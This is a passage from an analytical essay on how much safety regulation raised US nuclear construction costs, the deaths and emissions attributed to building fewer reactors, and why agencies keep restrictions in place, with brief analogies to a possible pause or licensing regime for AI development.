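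The 30 per cent is a share of the direct cost of one building, which made up only 3 to 4 per cent of the cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987. The Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) mistakenly gives it as regulation's minimum share of the whole increase in plant costs. Even for that one building, the figure is probably too low. The team that produced it counted some slowdowns that followed from NRC documentation rules as research, and acknowledged that engineers redesigned the building partly for safety and partly to make it simpler to build. If all the redesign was for safety, regulation's share would be about 60 per cent, and it would be higher still if the rules also caused the collapse in morale.

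The Institute for Progress also cites a much larger estimate from a 1980 study, which found that regulation alone raised the cost of a plant by 176 per cent between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s. Costs in the Energy Information Administration's sample rose by about 340 per cent over roughly the same period, so regulation would account for about half of the increase. The comparison is rough because the two studies may not count the same costs.

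### What the accident added

Nordhaus's evidence on Three Mile Island comes from a paper he wrote with Jessica Lovering and Arthur Yip. According to the summary in the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, they collected the overnight costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 per cent of all reactors ever built. Costs rose far more in the United States than elsewhere, and some countries had periods of falling costs. They concluded that nuclear technology does not inherently get more expensive.

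Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* cites what looks like the paper's clearest evidence against regulation. American reactors that were under construction at the time of the accident and later opened had median overnight costs 2.8 times those of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. Pielke attributes the difference to new requirements that the NRC imposed on half-built plants.

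Regulation surely caused some of the increase in cost, but these plants were also newer and often larger, and costs had already more than doubled between 1971 and 1978. Some utilities slowed construction because they were short of money or customers. Slower construction means paying engineers and supervisors for longer, which raises the overnight cost as well as the interest. The Institute for Progress reports an estimate that the changes required after the accident added only 10 per cent to a new plant's labour cost and 15 per cent to its materials cost. If this is right, the new rules were affordable for new plants, but applying them to plants that were already half built was much more expensive.

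The same data include the second St Lucie reactor, which took only about six years to build and had an overnight cost of $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. Its builders faced the same new NRC rules as everyone else. Few other utilities could have matched them, because they had the first St Lucie reactor to copy, but the wide spread in costs among plants of this period shows that costs depended on more than the rules.

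### France, South Korea and the navy

In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) objected mainly that the paper's overnight costs leave out interest, which is a large part of the cost of anything that takes ten years to build. They also said the official French figures omitted about €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs. Adding these and the full interest raised the cost of the French programme from €73 billion to €106 billion. South Korea was the only country where costs clearly kept falling, and its figures came from the national utility, with no independent audit. Koomey and his colleagues thought early demonstration reactors were too small to reveal much about modern ones.

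Koomey and his co-authors also complained that the data had not been released. The Breakthrough Institute now offers it for download, which answers that complaint, although nobody has audited the Korean numbers. Koomey and his co-authors have the stronger case on the cost trend outside the United States, because costs in most of the seven countries did rise from the 1970s onwards. But they agree that Three Mile Island raised American costs, through both new requirements and longer construction, and they don't dispute that the United States did worse than most. Neither side estimates how much of the rise in costs was due to regulation.

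France built 58 reactors between 1970 and 2000. By Grubler's own figures, they cost much less than American ones and took 2.6 years less to build on average. France also had strict safety rules, but its single national utility ordered long series of identical reactors and refused to alter a design partway through a series, saving engineers' good ideas for the next one. Costs still rose whenever the utility moved to a new type of reactor. More recently, at Flamanville, new requirements added years to the project because they arrived while manufacturers were already making the large components. France's trouble there was much like America's, though by then its builders were also out of practice.

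South Korea also has a single utility that designs and builds its reactors, and it started with proven foreign designs. A project abroad gives some reason to believe the Korean figures. At Barakah in the United Arab Emirates, a Korean company went about 25 per cent over budget on four reactors, and the fourth cost about half as much as the first.

Comparisons like these cannot isolate the effect of safety regulation, because France and South Korea differed from the United States in many other ways, including having one buyer instead of dozens and governments that wanted the plants. But the ALARA rule, a common explanation, cannot alone be why American reactors cost so much more, because every country with reactors has adopted it. The US Navy also follows ALARA and applies quality controls as thorough as the NRC's, yet the cost of a Virginia-class nuclear submarine fell from about $2.8 billion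 to under $2 billion in 2004 dollars as the builders simplified the design and automated more of the work. However, nuclear ships have always cost more than conventional ones, and a civilian reactor built equally well might still have been unable to compete with coal.

### Vogtle and Summer

In the 1990s the United States replaced its two-step licence with a single licence to build and operate, which a utility gets by submitting a complete design in advance. Utilities used it for two projects, each with two AP1000 reactors: Vogtle in Georgia and V.C. Summer in South Carolina. If the old licensing steps had been the main problem, these projects should have gone much better than those of the 1970s.

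The AP1000 projects at Vogtle and Summer went very badly. The estimate for Vogtle rose from $14 billion to $25 billion by 2017, and in 2023 the Institute for Progress reported that the project was more than 100 per cent over budget. The estimate for Summer rose from $9.8 billion to $25 billion, and the owners abandoned it in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. The AP1000 had far fewer valves and pumps than older reactors, but its designers had packed equipment so tightly that workers could not always install it. Factory-made sections arrived late and out of specification. Contractors had little nuclear experience, and misplaced reinforcing bars delayed Vogtle by six months and Summer by four. Eash-Gates and colleagues calculated that crews at the two sites installed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the rate in the industry's cost guidelines.

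Regulation did contribute to this. In 2009, seven years after Westinghouse had applied for approval of the design, the NRC required the containment to withstand an aircraft strike, and some people blame the redesign for delays at both sites. The single licence also unintentionally made it harder to change the design on site, and this design needed many changes. Because the NRC had approved it in full, builders needed several more layers of approval for any change.

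Defenders of the NRC can cite the two projects as proof that reactors are expensive for reasons other than licensing. Its critics can reply that the builders were inexperienced because regulation had stopped anyone from building for thirty years, but that reply depends on the original claim that regulation was the cause. Either way, a better licensing process did not bring back the cheap plants of the 1960s. Competition from natural gas also hurt nuclear power. It cannot explain why reactor orders collapsed in the mid-1970s, but by the 2010s gas was cheap enough to put several existing reactors at risk of early closure, even though their owners had already paid to build them.

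### Delay, interest and expectations

Most of these studies look for the direct cost of safety rules, and a rule can do much of its damage indirectly. Suppose that a utility spends a sum S on construction, evenly over T years, and pays interest at a rate r. When the plant opens it will have cost about

S × (e^(rT) − 1) / (rT)

At 3 per cent interest, a plant that takes five years to build costs 1.08 times its cost before interest, and one that takes ten years costs 1.17 times as much. At 10 per cent, the figures are 1.30 and 1.72. If regulators cause the five-year delay, they add about 8 per cent to the cost at the lower rate and about 32 per cent at the higher one. There is no correct way to divide the extra 24 points between the regulators and the higher interest rate, because removing either would eliminate them. The shares attributed to regulation and interest therefore need not add up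 to 100 per cent.

The effect of expected regulation is even harder to measure. A utility that thinks the rules may change during construction can order a coal plant instead, and the reactor it never ordered does not appear in any cost data. Most of the reactors that utilities cancelled during construction are also missing, and many of these were probably among the most troubled. A study of finished plants can therefore find that regulation had a modest effect even if it deterred many orders.

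Regulation can look more important than it was because it grew while other things were also slowing construction. The number of regulatory guides rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, but over the same years utilities took on much bigger reactors, construction productivity fell across the economy and utilities ran short of money. Some of the new rules also dealt with real faults. *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank usually critical of regulation, cites the Browns Ferry fire as a case where experience justified at least some tightening, and says that nobody knows whether the rules as a whole were worth their cost. A careful owner would have separated its safety cables after that fire even without the NRC, so counting the whole expense of such changes as a cost of regulation wrongly assumes that owners would have done nothing.

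### The share that regulation can bear

Regulation could have caused anywhere from about a third to well over half of the increase in construction costs. The lower figure assumes that Eash-Gates and colleagues' 30 per cent for the containment building holds for the whole plant, which nobody has shown. The 1980 study gives about half, and adding the interest that utilities paid during regulatory delays would raise the share. The share is probably largest for the plants that were half built in 1979, though much of the 2.8-fold jump in their costs had causes other than the new rules.

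Regulation seems to have played a smaller part in the collapse of orders. Weak demand and a shortage of money are enough to explain why utilities put off about half of their nuclear projects in 1974, and utilities did not blame regulation alone for any of the 100 reactors they had cancelled by 1982. Regulation could explain more of why they didn't start ordering again, since by then building a reactor was a long and expensive project that depended on what the rules would be ten years later. But the studies measure the cost of reactors that utilities built, and none estimates how many more utilities would have ordered under stable rules.

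## Estimates of the deaths and emissions caused by building fewer reactors

To estimate what the slowdown cost, researchers have to decide how many more reactors utilities would otherwise have built. Nobody has measured that number, so each study supplies its own, and this is one reason why their totals differ by millions of deaths. The rest of the calculation is simple multiplication:

deaths = E × (c × C + g × G − N)

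E is the electricity the missing reactors would have produced, and c and g are the shares of it that coal and gas supplied instead. C, G and N are the deaths per unit of electricity from coal, gas and nuclear power. c and g need not add up to one, because hydropower could have filled part of the gap, or people could have used less electricity. The same formula gives carbon dioxide emissions if emissions per unit of electricity replace the death rates.

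### Deaths per unit of electricity

Researchers usually count deaths per terawatt-hour (TWh) of electricity, which is a billion kilowatt-hours. A large reactor produces about seven or eight TWh a year. Most of the commonly cited rates come from a 2007 *Lancet* paper by Markandya and Wilkinson, who counted deaths from accidents and air pollution at every stage of supplying electricity in Europe, from extracting the fuel to disposing of the waste.

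The climate scientists Kharecha and Hansen took the death rates in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013) from that 2007 paper. Our World in Data, which published *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?*, has since revised its rates for nuclear power and hydropower, but its *Death rates from energy production per TWh* (2026) still relies on the 2007 paper for fossil fuels. For an earlier version of its nuclear rate, Our World in Data counted 4,000 expected deaths from Chernobyl and 574 from Fukushima, and attributed all but one of the Fukushima deaths to the stress of evacuation.

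Some estimates for coal are much higher. *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang 2017) used a world average of 60 deaths per TWh from an online compilation. In a note to the published version, Lang listed other people's estimates of 77 for China, 99 for India and 161 for the world.

| Deaths per TWh | Kharecha and Hansen | Our World in Data | Lang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 28.7 (range 7.2 to 114) | 25 | 60 |
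| Gas | 2.8 (range 0.7 to 11.2) | 3 | 4 |
| Nuclear | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Coal is about ten times as deadly as gas and hundreds of times as deadly as nuclear power in all three columns. But the 95 per cent confidence range for coal is very wide, and the true death rate depends on where a plant is, how many people live downwind and what filters it has. The rate has also fallen, so a single figure is likely to be too low for the 1980s or too high for recent years.

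### A worked example

Suppose utilities failed to build 100 large reactors, which would have produced 20,000 TWh over nearly 30 years, and coal plants supplied all of that electricity instead. At 25 deaths and one million tonnes of carbon dioxide per TWh, the missing reactors cost 500,000 lives and 20 billion tonnes of emissions. The reactors themselves would have caused about 600 deaths at Our World in Data's rate, which is small enough to ignore here. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different totals:

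| Assumption | Deaths | Carbon dioxide (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 500,000 | 20 |
| Utilities would have built only 50 of the reactors | 250,000 | 10 |
| Gas replaced all the output (3 deaths and 0.6 million tonnes per TWh) | 60,000 | 12 |
| Coal causes 7 deaths per TWh | 140,000 | 20 |
| Coal causes 114 deaths per TWh | 2,280,000 | 20 |
| Only 50 reactors, and coal and gas each replaced half the output | 140,000 | 8 |

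The death toll is much less certain than the emissions. A coal plant emits roughly the same amount of carbon dioxide per unit of electricity wherever it is, whereas death rates for coal vary by a factor of 16. Using gas instead of coal reduces deaths by almost 90 per cent but emissions by only 40 per cent, so the death toll depends more than emissions do on which fuel was used in place of nuclear power.

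These death counts exclude people harmed by climate change and cases of serious illness. Kharecha and Hansen estimate that serious illnesses outnumber deaths by about ten to one for fossil fuels and three to one for nuclear power.

### What existing reactors prevented

Kharecha and Hansen calculated that the world's nuclear plants prevented 1.84 million deaths and 64 billion tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions between 1971 and 2009. They assumed that fossil fuels would otherwise have supplied the electricity the reactors generated. They replaced reactors that averaged more than 65 per cent of their capacity with coal plants and the rest with gas plants, which made the worldwide replacement mix about 95 per cent coal and 5 per cent gas.

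Kharecha and Hansen assumed that coal would have replaced most of the nuclear power because coal plants were closer to nuclear plants in size, running hours and cost. Efficient gas plants could have done the same job, but they became available only in the early 1990s, after most reactors had opened. The choice of fuel matters much more for estimates of future deaths. They projected that nuclear power would prevent between 4.4 and 7 million deaths from 2010 to 2050 if it replaced only coal, and between 420,000 and 680,000 if it replaced only gas.

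The range around the 1.84 million is as wide as the range for coal. World Nuclear News, an industry outlet, puts the upper end at over 7.5 million in *Life-saving case for nuclear*, and the lower end would be about a quarter of the central figure. The energy scholar Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues published a critique. The pair replied in *Response to comment on "Prevented mortality and greenhouse gas emissions"* (2013), denying that they had picked the worst estimates for coal or assumed that nuclear power was the only major alternative to fossil fuels.

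The 1.84 million figure is an estimate of the deaths prevented by reactors that utilities built under the rules they faced, though critics of nuclear regulation sometimes cite it as the number of deaths caused by the slowdown. It shows that a large number of extra reactors could have saved many lives, but not how many extra reactors would have been built without the slowdown.

### What a larger building programme would have prevented

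Lang, a researcher at the Australian National University, estimated the deaths and emissions that building more reactors would have avoided worldwide under two scenarios. In the first, utilities kept opening reactors at the mid-1980s rate of 30 gigawatts a year until 2015. The world would then have had 1,096 gigawatts of nuclear capacity instead of 383. The reactors would have produced an extra 69,000 TWh in place of coal, avoiding 4.2 million deaths and 69 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. In the second scenario, construction kept accelerating as it had from 1960 to 1976. Reactors would have produced an extra 186,000 TWh, avoiding 9.5 million deaths and 174 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

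The extra output in Lang's first scenario is about the same as the total output used in Kharecha and Hansen's estimate, roughly 67,000 TWh. Lang's death toll is more than twice theirs because his death rate for coal is also more than twice theirs. At Kharecha and Hansen's rates, Lang's two totals would be about 2 million and 4.6 million deaths.

The larger scenario is hard to believe. In it, nuclear power replaces all of the world's coal-fired electricity and three-quarters of its gas-fired electricity by 2015. Lang accepted, in another note to the published version, that this was unlikely, because cheap nuclear power would also have increased electricity use. He also projected that if costs had kept falling as they did before 1970, American reactors would have cost at most $349 per kilowatt in 2015, when they actually cost $3,881. He saw no physical reason why this could not have happened,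 but utilities at the time were finding larger reactors harder to build than they had expected. A trend from the first few dozen plants is also weak evidence about the cost of the next thousand.

In a preliminary draft, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) estimated how much the growth in reactor numbers slowed after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. They compared 34 countries before and after the accident and found that the number of working reactors grew by 0.301 fewer per country per year afterwards. Over 38 years, that comes to 389 fewer reactors across the 34 countries.

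Using satellite measurements from 2001 to 2020, they then found that haze in the nearest city fell by more than 15 per cent when a nuclear plant opened. They converted this drop into fine-particle pollution and then into life expectancy, and concluded that the average plant saves about 816,000 years of life. Multiplying by 389 gives 318 million lost life-years, of which they assigned 141 million to the United States and 33 million to the United Kingdom.

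Makarin and colleagues warn readers not to take the figure literally, and there are good reasons not to. They count missing reactors but measure the benefit per plant, and many plants have several reactors. They also assume that Chernobyl prevented the construction of 173 reactors in the United States. But American utilities had ordered no reactors since 1978, so growth would have stopped once they finished the plants already under construction, even without Chernobyl.

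The standard calculation provides another check on the estimate of 318 million life-years. Suppose the shortfall of 389 reactors had grown at an even pace, so that each reactor lost an average of 19 years of operation at 7 TWh a year. That is about 52,000 TWh, or 1.5 million deaths at Kharecha and Hansen's rate for coal. Each victim would have had to lose more than 200 years of life to reach the estimated total, or about 100 years at Lang's higher rate. The estimate is therefore far too high, unless coal is much more deadly than any of these rates imply.

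The blog post *Chernobyl killed 4 million people*, by klementoninvesting, divides the life-years lost by an 80-year lifespan. The result is a number of whole lifetimes, which isn't comparable to counts of premature deaths because most people who die from air pollution have already lived for decades.

Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, estimated the effects of the Three Mile Island accident alone. They used a synthetic control, a statistical method that combines data from other countries into an artificial United States that matches the real one before 1979. The difference between the two after 1979 is supposed to be the effect of the accident. They found that without the accident the country could have had 200 more reactors today. From a similar comparison of patents, they inferred that the reactors would also have been about three times as powerful, so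 that nuclear power would have supplied 94 per cent of American electricity instead of 18 per cent. They estimated that this would have avoided 2.3 million deaths and 55 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions between 1979 and 2020.

This method fails if something else happened in the United States at about the same time, and Poberejsky and Gex note that demand was weak and projects were running over budget before the accident. Their estimate also depends heavily on their claim about more powerful reactors, which holds only if inventors would have kept finding ways to enlarge reactors when builders were already struggling with the ones they had.

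| Estimate | What it compares | Deaths | Carbon dioxide (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kharecha and Hansen | World's actual reactors, 1971–2009, with fossil plants in their place | 1.84 million prevented | 64 prevented |
| Lang, steady building | World, 1985–2015, with openings at the mid-1980s rate | 4.2 million | 69 |
| Lang, accelerating building | World, 1976–2015, with the 1960–76 trend continuing | 9.5 million | 174 |
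| Poberejsky and Gex | United States, 1979–2020, without Three Mile Island | 2.3 million | 55 |
| Makarin and colleagues | World since 1986, without Chernobyl | 318 million life-years | not estimated |

### What happened when countries closed working reactors

Reactor closures provide better evidence about one part of the calculation, the fuel that replaces nuclear power. When a government closes a working reactor, researchers know how much electricity was lost and can see which other plants run more, without having to guess how many reactors a utility would have built.

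Germany shut down about half of its nuclear capacity after the 2011 Fukushima accident, for reasons that had little to do with conditions in the German electricity market. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) used hourly power plant records and a machine-learning model to estimate how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants replaced most of the lost output. Makarin and colleagues report that a later version of the study put the social cost at three to eight billion euros a year, from higher local air pollution.

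The finding about coal is much more certain than the cost in euros. The cost also depends on how many people die from a given amount of pollution, which the researchers had to take from other studies, and on the value they assigned to each life. The uncertainty about death rates also affects the larger estimates.

According to Makarin and colleagues, Davis and Hausman (2016) found that when a large American nuclear plant closed in 2012, gas plants in the same state replaced its output, which raised both the cost of generating electricity and carbon dioxide emissions. At the rates above, the harm to health per unit of lost electricity would have been about a tenth of what it was where coal replaced nuclear power.

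Neither case shows directly what would have happened if American utilities had built more reactors in the 1980s. After a sudden closure, utilities have to run whatever plants they already have. A utility that cancels a reactor ten years before it expects to need the power can build a coal plant, buy electricity from a neighbour or find that its customers don't need the power. But the German result makes Kharecha and Hansen's assumption more plausible where utilities had spare coal plants.

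Some closures may also cause deaths unrelated to air pollution. If losing cheap nuclear electricity raises prices, poorer households may heat their homes less in winter. The standard calculation omits these deaths because it assumes that people use the same amount of electricity either way.

### Accidents that stricter rules may have prevented

The estimates above mostly leave out the benefits of stricter rules. Makarin and colleagues say they could not measure the safety gained by having fewer reactors, because meltdowns are rare and the damage from each varies so much.

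Because reactor accidents are rare, engineers estimate the risk by listing the ways equipment could fail and combining the probabilities. Makarin and colleagues cite one such estimate, of one damaged core per 20,000 years of operation, for the older type of reactor that most American plants use. If the changes after Three Mile Island had cut the risk sixfold everywhere, which was the upper estimate for some plants, 100 reactors running for 30 years would have had, on average, about 0.9 accidents under the old rules and 0.15 under the new ones.

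Such calculations include only the failures that analysts list, and regulators had not prepared for the one at Three Mile Island. A more pessimistic estimate uses the actual record. By March 1979, American reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years, and one core had melted. If that rate had continued, the 100 reactors in the worked example would have had six more meltdowns in 30 years. If each had killed 4,000 people, as many as the World Health Organization expects from Chernobyl, the total would be 24,000 deaths.

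That is well below the 500,000 deaths in the example if coal replaced the reactors, and below the 60,000 if gas did. It is also probably too high, since the containment at Three Mile Island held and almost no radioactive iodine escaped. But estimates of Chernobyl's toll differ greatly. Kharecha and Hansen cite a United Nations committee that could conclusively attribute only 43 deaths to the accident's radiation by 2006. Applying the linear no-threshold model to small doses across a whole continent can give totals well above 4,000. If the true toll were 40,000, six such accidents would kill 240,000 people, more than the gas plants would but fewer than the coal plants.

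Deaths are a poor measure of the harm done by a nuclear accident. The Chernobyl clean-up needed more than 500,000 people and, by an estimate that Makarin and colleagues cite, cost $68 billion. Belarus was still spending 6 per cent of its national budget on the consequences in 2002. Comparing regulation with air pollution only in terms of deaths leaves out most of what the rules were meant to prevent.

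An accident can also stop people building reactors elsewhere. If Poberejsky and Gex are even partly right that Three Mile Island kept many reactors from being built, a rule that prevented the accident would have saved far more lives by keeping the air cleaner than by reducing radiation exposure. Some of the deaths that critics attribute to regulation after 1979 could then equally be attributed to weak regulation before then.

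A rule that makes new reactors too expensive can keep old ones running for longer. Makarin and colleagues found that after Chernobyl the average reactor in a democracy became almost four years older relative to those in other countries. Using records of past incidents, they predicted that its risk of an accident had also risen. Designers of newer reactors say they should melt down much less often, so a country that stops building also gives up that improvement.

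### The share due to regulation

None of Kharecha and Hansen's total is attributable to regulation. Lang chose not to study what caused the slowdown, though he suspected that many of the causes stemmed from fear of nuclear power and governments' responses to it. His totals cover the whole world, and American licensing rules did not apply in Germany or Japan, even if other countries copied some of them. Makarin and colleagues mainly blame public fear after Chernobyl and the fossil fuel industry's use of that fear. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, an earlier version of their paper, attributes the decline to longer construction delays in democracies, which could have resulted from regulation or from shortages of money or customers. Poberejsky and Gex come closest to blaming regulation, describing the response to Three Mile Island as a de facto moratorium,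 but their method cannot separate the effects of the NRC's new rules from those of the financial trouble that utilities were already in.

In Germany, by contrast, the government ordered the closures, so policy caused nearly all of the resulting pollution. But the closures followed a political decision to give up nuclear power, not a gradual tightening of safety requirements by an agency.

A rough American estimate can start from the reactors that utilities ordered but never finished. Federal statistics list 259 orders and 132 full-power licences, which leaves 127 unfinished reactors. If each had produced 7 TWh a year for 30 years, they would have generated about 27,000 TWh. If coal replaced all of it, at 25 deaths per TWh, it would have caused about 670,000 deaths and 27 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions.

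Regulation was responsible for only part of this, because weak demand and lack of money would have ended many of the projects anyway. If regulation stopped a quarter of them, it caused about 170,000 of the deaths and 7 billion tonnes of the emissions. If gas would also have supplied half of the replacement power, the deaths fall to about 90,000. If, in addition, regulation stopped only a tenth of the projects, they fall to about 40,000. These fractions are illustrative, because no study has estimated what share of the projects regulation stopped.

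The death rate for American coal plants may also have been lower than 25 per TWh. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* describes a 2010 National Research Council study, which estimated that replacing all 104 American reactors with coal plants in 2005 would have caused thousands of extra deaths a year. A rate of 25 would imply about 18,000. If "thousands" means fewer than 10,000, the rate in 2005 was at most about 14.

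Regulation could also have kept utilities from ordering some reactors at all, and no list of those exists. Including them would raise the total, perhaps by a lot if stable rules had let builders cut costs as they gained experience. Winter and Bullock's claim that cheaper nuclear power could have prevented hundreds of thousands of deaths is therefore plausible for the United States. But it is true only if either regulation stopped a large share of the cancelled reactors and coal took their place, or utilities would otherwise have ordered many more.

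## Why agencies and legislatures keep restrictions in place

The NRC's backfit rule limited new requirements but left the old ones in force. Officials and legislators can have several reasons for keeping a restriction they would no longer adopt. The evidence for these reasons ranges from large statistical tests to little more than a footnote. Some of the reasons apply much more to a licensing agency than to an outright ban, and for others the opposite is true.

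### Blame for accidents and for delay

Officials can expect hearings and headlines if they approve something that later kills people, but they usually face no criticism for refusing something that would have saved lives, because nobody knows who would have been saved.

Suppose an agency must decide whether to allow a technology that would save B lives but has a probability p of causing a disaster that kills D people. Allowing it saves lives on balance if

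p × D < B

Officials who feel the full weight of a disaster, but only a fraction b of the weight of the lives lost by refusing, will allow it only if

p × D < b × B

Suppose D is 1,000, B is 50 and b is 5 per cent. If the probability of disaster is 1 per cent, allowing the technology kills 10 people on average and saves 50. But the officials count only 5 per cent of the lives saved, or 2.5, so they refuse. They would allow the technology only if the probability fell below 0.25 per cent, although the public would be better off with it at any probability below 5 per cent. If research halved the estimated probability every two years, the restriction would last almost nine years too long.

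Drug approval provides the most evidence on why restrictions stay in place. After the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, President Kennedy gave an award to Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who had held up its approval. Congress then passed a law in 1962 that required companies to prove that new drugs worked. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman reported that far fewer new drugs reached the market after the law. His critics replied that the number had begun to fall earlier and that it fell in other countries too.

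Peltzman's work covers the effect of the rules, not why officials were cautious. In a 2002 study, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter found that the FDA approved drugs faster when the disease had received more press attention and when richer organisations represented its patients. In the late 1980s people with AIDS protested at the agency's headquarters, and it later created faster routes to approval. So b rises when the people going without know what they are missing and can press officials about it. People who died from coal smoke because a utility had cancelled a reactor did not know the cancellation was the cause, and none of them protested outside the NRC. When the NRC tried to exempt tiny radiation doses from regulation in 1990, the people who came to its meetings wanted the commissioners to resign.

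Some of this caution may reflect what voters want. Many people would rather accept more deaths if they are scattered than fewer in a single disaster, and an agency that respects this preference is responding to the public as well as protecting itself. Legislators who vote on lifting a ban also risk more blame for an accident than for delay, though each shares that blame with hundreds of others.

### Mission and fees

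Critics of the NRC often blame its mission. After Congress separated regulation from promotion, nobody at the NRC was accountable for the electricity that utilities did not produce. The 1987 court ruling on backfits strengthened this effect by legally barring even brave officials from weighing cost against basic safety.

But much of the tightening began before the split, when the AEC was supposed to promote reactors as well as regulate them. The AEC proposed the hundredfold cut in permitted releases in 1971, and the NRC granted every operating licence that came before its hearing boards until 1984. The safety-only mission, which Congress has since changed, therefore better explains why the NRC kept existing requirements than why they accumulated.

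Critics also object to the NRC's fees. A 1990 budget law made the agency collect nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. It raises part of this through annual charges on licence holders and part by billing applicants for the hours staff spend on their cases. An applicant pays for every round of questions and can't know the final bill in advance.

The NRC does not profit directly from slow reviews, because Congress decides how much it can spend, and if applicants pay more, licence holders pay less. Long reviews may still help the agency defend its next budget request, and hourly billing removes one reason to hurry. The 1990 law cannot explain why utilities stopped applying for construction permits, because they had stopped twelve years earlier. It is more likely to have deterred small companies with new designs, which have no income from existing plants to pay the bills.

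The FDA's experience suggests that fee design matters. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies a set fee for each application in return for accepting target dates for its decisions. Review times fell over the following years. The FDA also used the money to hire many more reviewers, so the target dates may not be the only cause.

### The cost of changing a rule

The argument about rulemaking ossification began as a complaint that agencies could not regulate enough. In *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, McGarity (1992) argued that notice-and-comment rulemaking had accumulated so much extra procedure that it had lost much of its advantage over deciding cases one at a time. He thought agencies were failing to write rules, taking too long over them, dropping proposals and finding ways around the process.

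McGarity later applied the argument to old rules in evidence to a Senate subcommittee. An agency that has endured the expense and turmoil of writing a rule "has every incentive to leave well enough alone" (McGarity 2013, *Testimony of Thomas O. McGarity*). Nearly every president since Jimmy Carter had told agencies to look for outdated rules, but they remained reluctant. The Environmental Protection Agency must by law re-examine its main air quality standards every five years, but McGarity said it had rarely finished on time unless someone sued. Agencies also become warier of experiments because they expect to be stuck with the results.

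McGarity's account of "interim final" rules is the most relevant to a temporary pause. An agency that claims an urgent need can put such a rule into force at once and invite comments afterwards. It is then supposed to issue a final version, but nothing compels it to, and he said that interim rules tend to become permanent. If the agency needs the full procedure to undo the rule, the result is a ratchet, because restrictions are easier to impose than to lift.

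Other scholars have tested whether rulemaking slowed down. Yackee and Yackee collected 2,792 proposals that the Department of the Interior published between 1950 and 1990, on subjects from endangered species to mining. They compared the period up to 1975 with the later years, when the process had supposedly ossified. Excluding the early 1950s, when the department rarely used the procedure, it issued over 50 per cent more rules a year in the later period.

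| Department of the Interior proposals | Up to 1975 | 1976–90 |
|---|---|---|
| Became final rules | 89% | 88% |
| Of those, final within 200 days | about 80% | about 40% |
| Of those, final within a year | about 90% | about 65% |

The delay was real, but few rules took anything like the five years that McGarity had complained of. Yackee and Yackee (2010), in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, had already covered all the active rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that extra procedure might even speed rules up, at least until a proposal had been pending for a while. Yackee and Yackee (2025), in *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, surveyed 1,460 leaders of state agencies and again concluded that fears of ossification may be exaggerated. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship reviews, two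 older studies had similar findings. One found barely any link between White House review and how long 150 environmental rules took. The other looked at 71 cases in which courts had sent rules back and found that agencies still mostly got what they wanted.

Pierce replied that the people who know each agency best regard ossification as a serious problem. McGarity accepted that the process works reasonably well for routine rules, such as the hundreds of limits on pesticide residues, and restricted his claim to rules that companies will spend heavily to fight. The Interior data partly fit this narrower claim. The Fish and Wildlife Service finished nearly all its ordinary rules within a year but fewer than 60 per cent of its rules on endangered species, which involve more politics and harder science. A rule about which AI models companies may train would surely be contested.

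These studies measure how many rules agencies issue and how quickly, but provide little evidence on how often agencies repeal them. Yackee and Yackee acknowledge that they could not count rules that agencies were deterred from proposing. According to a Cato Institute article, the federal code of regulations has about five times as many pages as in 1946, and had over 30 per cent more in 2006 than in 1980. This growth fits a failure to remove rules better than an inability to make them, though new laws could also have added many of the pages.

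### Groups that gain from keeping a restriction

A restriction can create its own supporters. In a 1999 paper, the economists Stephen Coate and Stephen Morris argued that firms respond to a policy by making investments that pay off only while it lasts. Suppose a licence costs each AI company $50 million in tests and paperwork. Before the rule exists, a company will lobby against it. Once the company has spent the money, abolishing the rule would let new rivals enter without paying for a licence, so it may lobby to keep the rule. A legislature that listens to lobbyists could then keep a rule it would refuse to introduce. Inspectors, lawyers and consultants whose work depends on the rule also have an interest in keeping it.

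Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed in 1991 that a useful reform can fail even without lobbying. Suppose a reform would make 60 of 100 voters $1,000 better off and the other 40 $1,000 worse off. Forty of the winners know who they are. The remaining 60 voters know that only 20 of them will win, but not which 20. Each of them expects to lose about $333 on average, so the reform fails by 60 votes to 40, although 60 voters would choose to keep it once they had seen the results. Lifting an AI restriction could go the same way. The patients whom a future drug would cure do not know who they are, while many workers can already picture losing their jobs.

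The same reasoning favours whatever policy is already in place, so it should also make a pause hard to start. If a frightening event led to a pause anyway, the same reluctance to change policy would then help keep the pause in place.

The history of nuclear power gives Coate and Morris little support. Most utilities had local monopolies, so those with finished reactors gained nothing by stopping others from building them, and they mostly complained about the rules. Coal and gas suppliers did gain from keeping reactors from being built. Groups that had organised against reactors also stayed organised, and the Union of Concerned Scientists went to court over the backfit rule. AI companies sell to the same customers nationwide, so those with licences would have more reason than the utilities did to keep new rivals out.

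### Losing supporters and skills

When an industry stops building, it also loses the people who would argue for starting again. Students choose other subjects, suppliers close specialised factories and experienced managers retire. Anyone who proposes to lift the restriction then has fewer allies and can promise less, because the first new projects will be slow and expensive. The Vogtle and Summer reactor projects, which had inexperienced contractors, were both.

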